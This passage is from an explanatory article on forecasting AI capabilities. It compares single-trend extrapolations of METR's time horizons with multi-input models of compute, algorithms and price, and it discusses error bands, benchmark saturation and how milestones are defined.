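# Single-driver and multi-input models of AI progress and their forecast records

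## One driver or several: the two kinds of forecast

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, or how capable they will be by a given date. Most quantitative forecasts use one of two kinds of model. A single-driver model extends the trend in one series, such as test scores or the computing power used in training, and reads the forecast off the extended line. A multi-input model projects two or more inputs separately, such as spending, chip prices and the quality of algorithms, and combines them using a stated formula. Some multi-input models, called feedback models, also include a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research.

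METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a simple way to forecast when an AI system will do a month of skilled software work alone. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tracked the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes with 50% reliability. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. A working month is 167 hours, roughly 91 times as long, so reaching it would take six and a half doublings, or a little under four years. The trend line reaches one month slightly later, in mid-2029, because o3 was above it. A line fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025 is steeper and reaches one month in 2027 or even late 2026.

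The same arithmetic gives an earlier date with newer data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Going from 27 hours to 167 requires 2.6 doublings, which at that rate would take until about September 2027.

A multi-input model forecasts the horizon from the factors that raise it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the horizon as depending on computing power and algorithms. It uses OpenAI's projection of its own spending, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. The model puts the arrival of one-month tasks in 2033, while extrapolating the past trend gives 2029. Both forecasts use the same past measurements, and the four-year difference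 comes from the assumption about future computing power.

The AI Futures Model, a feedback model that the forecasting group AI Futures Project described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), also begins with METR's trend. It bends the trend upward as AI takes over research work and downward if the supply of chips, money or staff grows more slowly.

### The inputs

Compute is the number of calculations used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and at that pace it would be some 3,000 times larger by 2030. Besides training the final model, developers use compute for experiments to find out which methods work and for inference, which is running a finished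 model for its users. In one version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training accounts for a tenth of all research compute.

The compute used in a training run depends on how much is spent and on hardware price, which forecasters state in FLOP per dollar, meaning the number of calculations a chip performs over its working life divided by the chip's cost. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, built a forecasting model in 2023 that treats spending and hardware price separately. In the model, the largest training run of that year cost $61 million and hardware provided 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, for a total of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Separating the two is useful because they have different limits. Spending on one training run cannot outgrow the world economy, so the model caps it at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product. Hardware is capped because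 specialising chips for AI eventually brings little further gain.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It rises as methods improve, but its growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Estimates depend heavily on the period and the method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts a standard estimate of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023 with 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. The higher estimate measures how quickly the most compute-efficient models catch up with a level of ability that others have already reached, and it includes training done after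 a model's initial training.

There is no settled way to include data in these models. Better training data lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute, so most estimates of algorithmic efficiency already include its effect, and Epoch AI suspects that it accounts for most of the gains. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% of the training compute. The AI Futures Model has no separate term for data and in effect assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, guesses that modeling data properly would make its forecast dates slightly later.

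The last input is researchers, who find the better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues leave them out of their main model, assuming that compute for experiments limits research more than people do. To check how much this matters, they add staff to the model, using an estimate that OpenAI's workforce grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without staff. Leaving researchers out therefore makes little difference while humans do the research. Once AI systems do it, the supply of labour could grow far faster than any company hires, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model does not cover that case.

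### Effective compute

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Suppose a developer trains this year's model with 4 times the compute of last year's, and better methods have made training 3 times as efficient. The new model has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute. With last year's methods, the developer would have needed 12 times last year's compute to match it.

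After one, two and three years, such growth gives total factors of 12, 144 and 1,728. On an ordinary axis, the third value is so large that the first two sit near the bottom of the chart. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten, or order of magnitude, the same height, so steady multiplication becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. Compute's factor of 4 is 0.60 orders of magnitude and the other factor of 3 is 0.48, so compute accounts for a little over half of the total of 1.08. The doubling time is constant, at about 3.3 months.

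Differences in yearly growth compound quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the gains from better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms to get growth in effective compute of about 10 times a year, which it calls conservative. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a forum post, estimates yearly growth of 4.5 times from compute and 6.3 times from software, or about 28 times together. After five years at these rates, the two estimates of effective compute differ by a factor of about 180.

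Multiplying the two growth rates also assumes that either would continue without the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. The paper compares the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In Epoch AI's account of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Because the same invention helps more in a bigger run, some of the progress credited to new ideas may come from growth in compute. Applying the results of these small experiments to leading models means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. If the finding holds at that scale, a forecaster who assumes slower compute growth but leaves efficiency growing at its old rate will understate the slowdown.

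### From a plain trend to a feedback loop

The two kinds of model shade into each other, and it helps to lay them out by how much the forecaster projects.

- A trend over time: the forecaster extends a capability score against the calendar, as METR did to reach mid-2029. No input appears in the forecast. It assumes that whatever raised the score in the past will go on raising it at the same rate.
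- One input: the forecaster extends a single input, usually compute, up to the level that the milestone seems to need. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked this way in 1988, when he set the growth of computing power against an estimate of what the human brain does.
- Several inputs multiplied: Epoch AI's 2023 model multiplies investment, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency for each future year, every one with its own growth rate and ceiling. The milestone arrives in the first year in which the product exceeds an estimated requirement. None of the inputs affects the others.
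- Several inputs that feed back: in the AI Futures Model, AI takes over coding and later the choice of experiments. Research then goes faster, effective compute rises faster, and more capable AI follows.

Single-driver models extend a trend over time or forecast from one input. Multi-input models multiply several inputs, with or without feedback. Some forecasters run several kinds side by side. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when an AI will make human AI researchers obsolete. Extending a single trend, how much staff say AI speeds up their work, gave mid-2028. The AI Futures Model, restricted to simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, gave a median of February 2027.

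A forecast based on effective compute is a multi-input model, even though effective compute appears on a chart as one line rising by an order of magnitude a year. Nobody observes effective compute directly. *From AGI to ASI* estimated growth in hardware, investment and algorithms and multiplied them to get the line, which bends if any of the three slows down. A forecast that extends METR's time-horizon trend has a single driver, because the forecaster doesn't project compute, algorithms or data, although all three push the time horizon up.

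A forecast is multi-input if it depends on more than one separate projection, and the model by Whitfill and colleagues only just qualifies. It derives algorithmic progress from compute, so compute is the only variable in its formula, and if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. But its compute projection combines OpenAI's planned spending with a separate assumption about FLOP per dollar.

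### Where a forecast can go wrong

Any of these forecasts can fail in its projected inputs, in the link from inputs to capability, or in the definition of the milestone. It helps to know which one failed, because an error in one alone can make the forecast miss the date by years.

Errors in the projected inputs are the easiest to picture. The gap between 2029 and 2033 comes entirely from projecting a different path for compute. A plain trend over time can go wrong in the same way, but the error is harder to see because the forecaster assumes steady growth in the inputs without saying so.

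The link from inputs to capability is how much ability a given amount of effective compute produces. To estimate it, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share their algorithms but differ in compute. Ten times the compute went with a time horizon a little under three times as long, fairly steadily over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. The levelling off may be an accident of how the developers trained the largest models, since adjusting for that improved the fit. If it is real, the slowdown in compute could delay progress much more. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the slowdown delayed one-week tasks by seven years, compared with two years in the main forecast. Two families are weak evidence for choosing between those numbers. Other forecasters disagree about the opposite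 possibility, that the time horizon grows faster as effective compute increases.

The definition of the milestone can move the date just as far. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is four to six times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. At a seven-month doubling time, models would therefore reach month-long tasks 14 to 18 months later at 80% than at 50%. The wait is longer if compute growth slows, and Whitfill and colleagues project that models will reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Some milestones have no agreed translation into a measurable score. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to forecast when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, but they concluded that it was unclear which time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon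 does.

### Backtests, overfitting and structural breaks

To backtest a model, a forecaster fits it only to data from before some past date and compares its predictions with what followed. Kwa and colleagues did something similar in reverse. They took the trend among AI models from 2023 to 2025, leaving out the set of very short tasks, and found that it matched the trend going back to 2019.

Overfitting means matching the noise in past data so closely that forecasts get worse. Even a straight line can overfit when the record is very short. For example, one way to estimate algorithmic efficiency is to plot the compute that successive models needed to reach a given level of performance and measure the slope. Epoch AI found that with only a handful of models, this method can give an implausible improvement of 30,000 times a year. The risk of overfitting also grows with the number of adjustable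 parameters. The AI Futures Model has 33, and the AI Futures Project says that only some are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

A structural break is a lasting change in the rate of a trend, or in the relation between inputs and output. For example, training compute began to grow faster around 2010, at the start of the deep learning era. Forecasts from a line fitted to the preceding decades would have been too low year after year.

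A change in the trend is hard to distinguish from noise at first. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubled every 143 days among 2024 models, compared with every 207 days over the whole period since 2019, but they had little confidence in the faster rate because it was based on only seven frontier models. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, but warned that this depends somewhat on which tasks are included. The November 2026 figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is shorter still.

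## Choosing what to forecast and how to measure it

Scoring a forecast requires comparing it with an outcome the forecaster defined beforehand. Forecasters of AI progress mostly choose one of four outcomes: the percentage a model scores on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions), its place on an index that combines many benchmarks, its time horizon, or the date of a milestone.

| Outcome | What it can settle | When | Main difficulty |
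|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark percentage | Whether models improved on one fixed test | Soon after a model's release | Scores bunch up near a ceiling |
| Capabilities index | Whether models improved across many tests | Once a model has taken enough of them | The units have no everyday meaning |
| Time horizon | How long a software task a model can do, if the task is well specified | Weeks after release, if METR tests the model | The estimate depends on the task suite |
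| Milestone date | Whether a particular ability has arrived | On arrival, or at a deadline | People can disagree about whether it has arrived |

### Benchmark percentages and log-odds

A benchmark percentage is the quickest outcome to check, but it soon stops being useful. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, tracks scores on MMLU, a test covering subjects from astronomy to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating. AI companies have stopped reporting the score.

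A straight-line forecast of percentage scores also eventually exceeds 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, the best model scored 13.4% in early 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7% in April 2026. If the top score rose by the same 31.3 points in each later period of that length, it would reach 76% after one and 107% after two.

Forecasting a benchmark score on a log-odds scale keeps the forecast below 100%, however far the forecaster extends the line. The odds of a correct answer are p / (1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On Humanity's Last Exam the odds rose from 0.155 to 0.81, a factor of 5.2. Two more increases by the same factor would give odds of 4.2 and then 22, which are scores of 81% and 96%.

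The log-odds scale also gives a better idea of how much a gain matters. Going from 50% to 55% accuracy removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths of them. Both are gains of five percentage points, but in log-odds they are 0.20 and 1.84.

A forecaster who uses ordinary log-odds assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. On MMLU, guessing gives 25%, and flawed questions lower the ceiling to about 93.5%. A forecaster can allow for both by using (p − 25) / (93.5 − p) as the odds, with p in percent. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, the ordinary odds rose 1.4-fold and the adjusted odds 2.3-fold. If the true ceiling were 92%, the adjusted odds would have risen 3.3-fold. When scores are close to the ceiling, a small error in estimating it changes the measured rate of progress a lot, so the forecaster should switch to a harder test.

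### The capabilities index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a forecast can outlast any single test. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together. Each model has one ability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model's log-odds on a benchmark are the slope multiplied by the difference between ability and difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale if other models' results link the tests.

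The index can show whether a model reached a forecast value or whether one model is ahead of another, but it is less clear that it can show whether progress has sped up. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that a claim of faster progress needs an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. He thinks no measure of AI ability has this property. If he is right, forecasts of ECI values can still be scored, but a bend in the ECI line may come from uneven units rather than a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI also has to add new benchmarks as old ones saturate, and these can change older models' scores because it estimates all the numbers jointly.

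### How METR gets a time horizon

The time horizon has units that people understand, which is much of its appeal. METR produces it in five steps.

1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths. The original suite had 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies.
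2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 such attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by people with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no successful human time, a researcher estimates the length.
3. The AI system tries each task about eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
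4. METR fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to task length, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

In the curve from step 4, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h / t)^β, where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is two hours and β is 1. The odds are then 4 to 1 (80%) on a 30-minute task, 1 to 1 (50%) on a two-hour task, and 1 to 4 (20%) on an eight-hour task. Since 80% success means odds of 4 to 1, the 80% horizon for any β is h divided by 4^(1/β). A shallower curve with the same h has a smaller β and so a shorter 80% horizon.

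A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often read it as the time an AI can work alone. AI agents usually finish tasks several times faster than a person. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

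The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. METR's testers start without background on the project, like new hires. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI systems did about as well as predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times.

### How the scale moves

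In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73 and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to seventeenfold.

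A forecast of a time horizon has to name the task suite and say what happens if METR replaces it. Suppose someone had forecast in early 2025 that a model released by that August would have a horizon of at least three hours. GPT-5, released that month, has a horizon of 138 minutes on the old suite and 214 minutes on the new one, so the forecast is wrong on the old suite and right on the new one, even though the model is the same. A forecast should also allow for models that METR never tests, since METR doesn't promise to cover every release.

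A larger problem appears when a model can do most of the hardest tasks, because METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails to locate the 50% point. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or almost eleven months of progress at the 89-day doubling time.

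At this range, statistical choices also matter. METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was better than the real one, because occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed its 50% point further out. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the same horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done so well on a handful of them.

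The human times are noisy too, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a reason to forecast the growth rate instead of the level, although the January revision shows that new tasks can change the growth rate by more than 10%.

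Even with perfect timing, equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each length is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this 2-to-30-minute range between 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was under 4 minutes on the new suite, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes. The small rise in difficulty over that range may explain some of the fast growth in those two years.

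METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the January suite. Kinniment and colleagues used harder tasks in November 2026, which made long horizons measurable again. But the difference between the 27 hours measured on those tasks and the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6 reflects both AI progress and the change of suite.

### Well-specified tasks and real work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks badly overstate what AI does in real work. He converted ECI scores into METR-style horizons and compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside the companies. For comparable models at 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the conversion gave 26.7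 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure, implying that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides data for a rough check, covering research tasks that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates by how long each task would take a person. The last two columns below apply METR's formula to the midpoint of each time band.

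| Month in 2026 | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | about 2.2 hours | about 16 minutes |

An 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so his account of OpenAI's side holds up. His 80% figure for METR's side, 26.7 hours, looks too high because it is about what METR measured in November for 50% success, and 80% horizons are usually several times shorter. At 50%, where both sides have better data, METR's 27 hours is still about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

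Naam also says that the gap is growing, and the table partly supports him. OpenAI's implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months in METR's November update, while the 80% horizon barely moved. But each row is estimated from two success rates, and the 80% column extrapolates the curve far below two hours, the shortest length in either band. OpenAI's researchers may also give the agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

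Naam's list of objections also includes impossible tasks, which matter most at the 80% success threshold. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which raises the required odds from 4 to 8. With β at 1, the impossible tasks would halve the 80% horizon but shorten the 50% horizon by only a fifth. METR's suite is much less exposed to this problem because METR checks its tasks and removes faulty ones.

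The main reply to Naam is that the two sets of numbers measure different outcomes. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day. Real work often has unclear goals and depends on knowledge of the project. Results vary widely even within OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

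On this view, METR's trend can be right about well-specified tasks and still be a poor guide to when AI will take over research. The evidence on whether AI improves as quickly on messy work is mixed. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for messiness. AI did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on the task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

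Despite its faults, a measure like OpenAI's is better for forecasting when AI will be able to do a researcher's job. However, it has a short record, and outsiders cannot repeat it. METR's measure has a longer record and covers models from many companies, so forecasters can use it to settle disputes much sooner.

### Milestone dates

People often care most about when a milestone will be reached, but milestone dates are the slowest outcome to score. Nobody can check a median forecast of 2033 for years. A probability for a fixed deadline is easier to score. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that an ability will arrive before 2028, anyone can check on January 1, 2028 whether it has arrived.

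Forecast milestones have to be worded exactly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Whether a milestone such as "AI completes day-long research tasks" has been reached could therefore depend on whether human help is allowed. It also depends on whether "day-long" refers to the agent's working time, as in the Fortune figure, or the time a person would need, as in METR's measurements.

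Defining a milestone as a time horizon makes it more precise, but someone still has to build tasks long enough to test it. The hardest tasks in METR's suite before the November update took people about 30 hours. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could leave their jobs for a month to do it. Cotra doubts that a time horizon is still meaningful at that length, because most month-long software projects consist of shorter pieces that several people can work on at once. AI agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, and such projects would be much shorter by that measure.

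## Forecasting from one driver

To forecast from one driver, a forecaster picks a series, fits a straight line to its logarithm, extends the line to the level that matters, and puts an error band around the result. Two people using this method can get dates years apart because they choose different series or fit the line to different stretches of the record.

### Fitting and extending the line

If y is the natural logarithm of the series and t is time in years, the line is

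y = a + b × t

The slope b is the growth rate in log points a year, and the doubling time is 0.693 / b years. A time horizon that doubles every seven months has a slope of 1.19 and grows 3.3-fold a year. To date a milestone, the forecaster divides the required value by the current one, takes the base-2 logarithm to get the number of doublings, and multiplies by the doubling time.

METR compared the exponential with a linear trend and with a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and reaches infinity at a finite date. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either. METR also rejects the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because the data show no slowdown and, with only the left half of the curve available, tiny differences in the data greatly change the predicted ceiling. The time horizon may still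 level off, but the data are not yet enough to predict where.

### A month of work, dated from the calendar

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. A working month of 167 hours is 33 times as long, or 5.1 doublings away. Models would reach it about 35 months later, in late 2028, if the time horizon doubled every seven months, or about 18 months later, in May 2027, if it doubled every 3.6 months, the rate that Kinniment and colleagues found.

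The estimated doubling time depends on how much of the record the forecaster uses. The table applies four of METR's estimates to the same five-hour starting point.

| Record used | Doubling time | Models reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | August 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | May 2027 |

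METR rounds the 196 days in the top row to "7 months". Using the rounded figure moves the forecast from August to November 2028, but the choice of time window matters much more. METR gives an interval of 162 to 223 days for the whole record, which puts the date between February and December 2028. For the record since 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days, which puts the date between May 2027 and February 2028. The two date ranges share only February 2028, so a forecaster who reports one window with its interval leaves out most of the uncertainty.

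A long window averages out more noise, but it assumes a constant rate of progress. A short window detects a change in that rate sooner but is more easily skewed by a lucky run of releases. It's best to choose the window before seeing the date it implies, and to publish that date alongside the dates from two or three other windows.

An error in the starting value matters less. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With a seven-month doubling time, the low end would delay the date by about six months and the high end would bring it forward by about eight. With a 3.6-month doubling time, both shifts are about half as large.

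The measured horizon rose from five hours in November 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 50 hours. METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so the shortfall may not be real. It does explain why the forecast is May 2027 when starting from five hours and September 2027 when starting from 27 hours.

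### How wide the error band should be

Forecasters usually base error bands on how far past points lie from the fitted line, but these bands tend to be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a better method and tested it on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer.

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. An unusually large fall in cost therefore lowers the level from which all later changes start, whereas a forecast from an ordinary fitted line assumes that cost will return to the line. The random-walk forecast is the latest value plus the average yearly change multiplied by the number of years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that it is more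 accurate on average than the fitted line, especially over short periods.

Suppose a forecaster has m yearly changes to learn from and looks τ years ahead, and the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of K. The expected squared error of the forecast, in log points, is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate however well the forecaster knows the drift. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, an error that grows in proportion to the distance ahead. This term dominates when the record is short and shrinks as the record gets longer. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) corrects for estimating K from the same few points. To get a band, the forecaster multiplies K by the square root of (τ + τ²/m) and then by a value from Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve when m is small.

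Farmer and Lafond tested this by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from each past year, using only the previous five yearly changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors from very different technologies followed nearly the same distribution after Farmer and Lafond allowed for random shocks that tend to carry over from one year to the next, which widens the forecast range. Some of the series contained structural breaks, so the test includes their effect on the errors.

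Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger yearly shocks. The standard deviation of the shocks is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the improvement rate. The cost of milk fell by 0.02 log points a year, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.83. They know of no reason to expect this relationship, but raise the possibility that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations.

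Forecasters can use the relation to estimate the noise level when a series is too short to measure it directly. For a time horizon that doubles every seven months, the improvement rate is 1.19, which implies shocks of about 0.92. The forecast below starts at five hours and uses six yearly changes, from 2019 to 2025.

| Date | Central forecast | 80% band |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 16 hours | 4 to 72 hours |
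| November 2027 | 54 hours | 6 to 500 hours |
| November 2028 | 177 hours | 10 to 3,200 hours |

The 27 hours that METR measured in November 2026 lies inside the band. By late 2028 the band runs from a little over a working day to a year and a half of work. If the forecaster used only three yearly changes, the band would be about 50% wider on a log scale, even with the same noise.

These bands may be too wide, since the AI trend has so far been fairly smooth. The borrowed noise level is also an extrapolation, because no technology in the sample improved as fast as the time horizon. But the bands could also be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, which leaves out trends that stalled early, the ones a forecaster of AI should worry about.

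METR's interval for the doubling time is much narrower, about 15% either side, because METR computes it by resampling the tasks and the attempts at them. It covers chance variation in the test results but not the possibility that AI progress itself speeds up or slows down. With the borrowed noise, the standard error of the slope alone is about 32%.

### When a known ability becomes cheap

Gains in algorithmic efficiency reach buyers as lower prices, and prices are easier to observe than training methods. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles.

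In one example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

The cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. If the rate falls steadily between those two values, a new ability becomes about 350 times cheaper in its first two years, compared with 169 times at the average rate of 13-fold a year.

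If an AI system does a task for $500 that a person does for $50, its price has to fall more than tenfold before it is cheaper than the person.

- At the average rate of 13-fold a year, that takes 11 months.
- If the ability is already two years old and the price falls 4.7-fold a year, it takes 18 months.
- At the 2.1-fold a year that follows from another price index, it takes just over three years.

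Zhu (2026) finds the slowest rate in *The Price of Intelligence*, which matched 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to their benchmark scores. At constant quality, the price fell by 0.73 log points a year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, increased the use of tokens (the chunks of text that AI companies charge for) faster than the price per token fell. Zhu's estimate is probably lower than Roodman and Bye's partly because they follow the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu's index covers models across the market. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months should expect a decline closer to the 13-fold figure.

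Neither number is very firm. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models stayed nearly the same, but the yearly price decline changed by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate. Earlier estimates varied even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines ranging from about threefold on one mathematics benchmark to as much as 1,000-fold at some performance levels.

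A price series can't show when models will first gain an ability, because it begins only when some model has that ability. A forecaster couldn't have used 2023 prices to predict when a model would first score 75% on GPQA Diamond. Some of the 13-fold decline comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, and some comes from training small models on the output of large ones, which a company can do only after the large one exists. It's therefore a mistake to treat the whole decline as the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and multiply it into a forecast of the best models.

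To forecast when AI will do month-long tasks affordably, a forecaster therefore needs another data series to estimate when a model will first be able to do them at all, and then uses the price trend to estimate how much longer they will take to become affordable. If that model arrives in May 2027 and costs ten times too much, the price decline for new abilities would make the tasks affordable around the end of 2027.

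### From compute to time horizons

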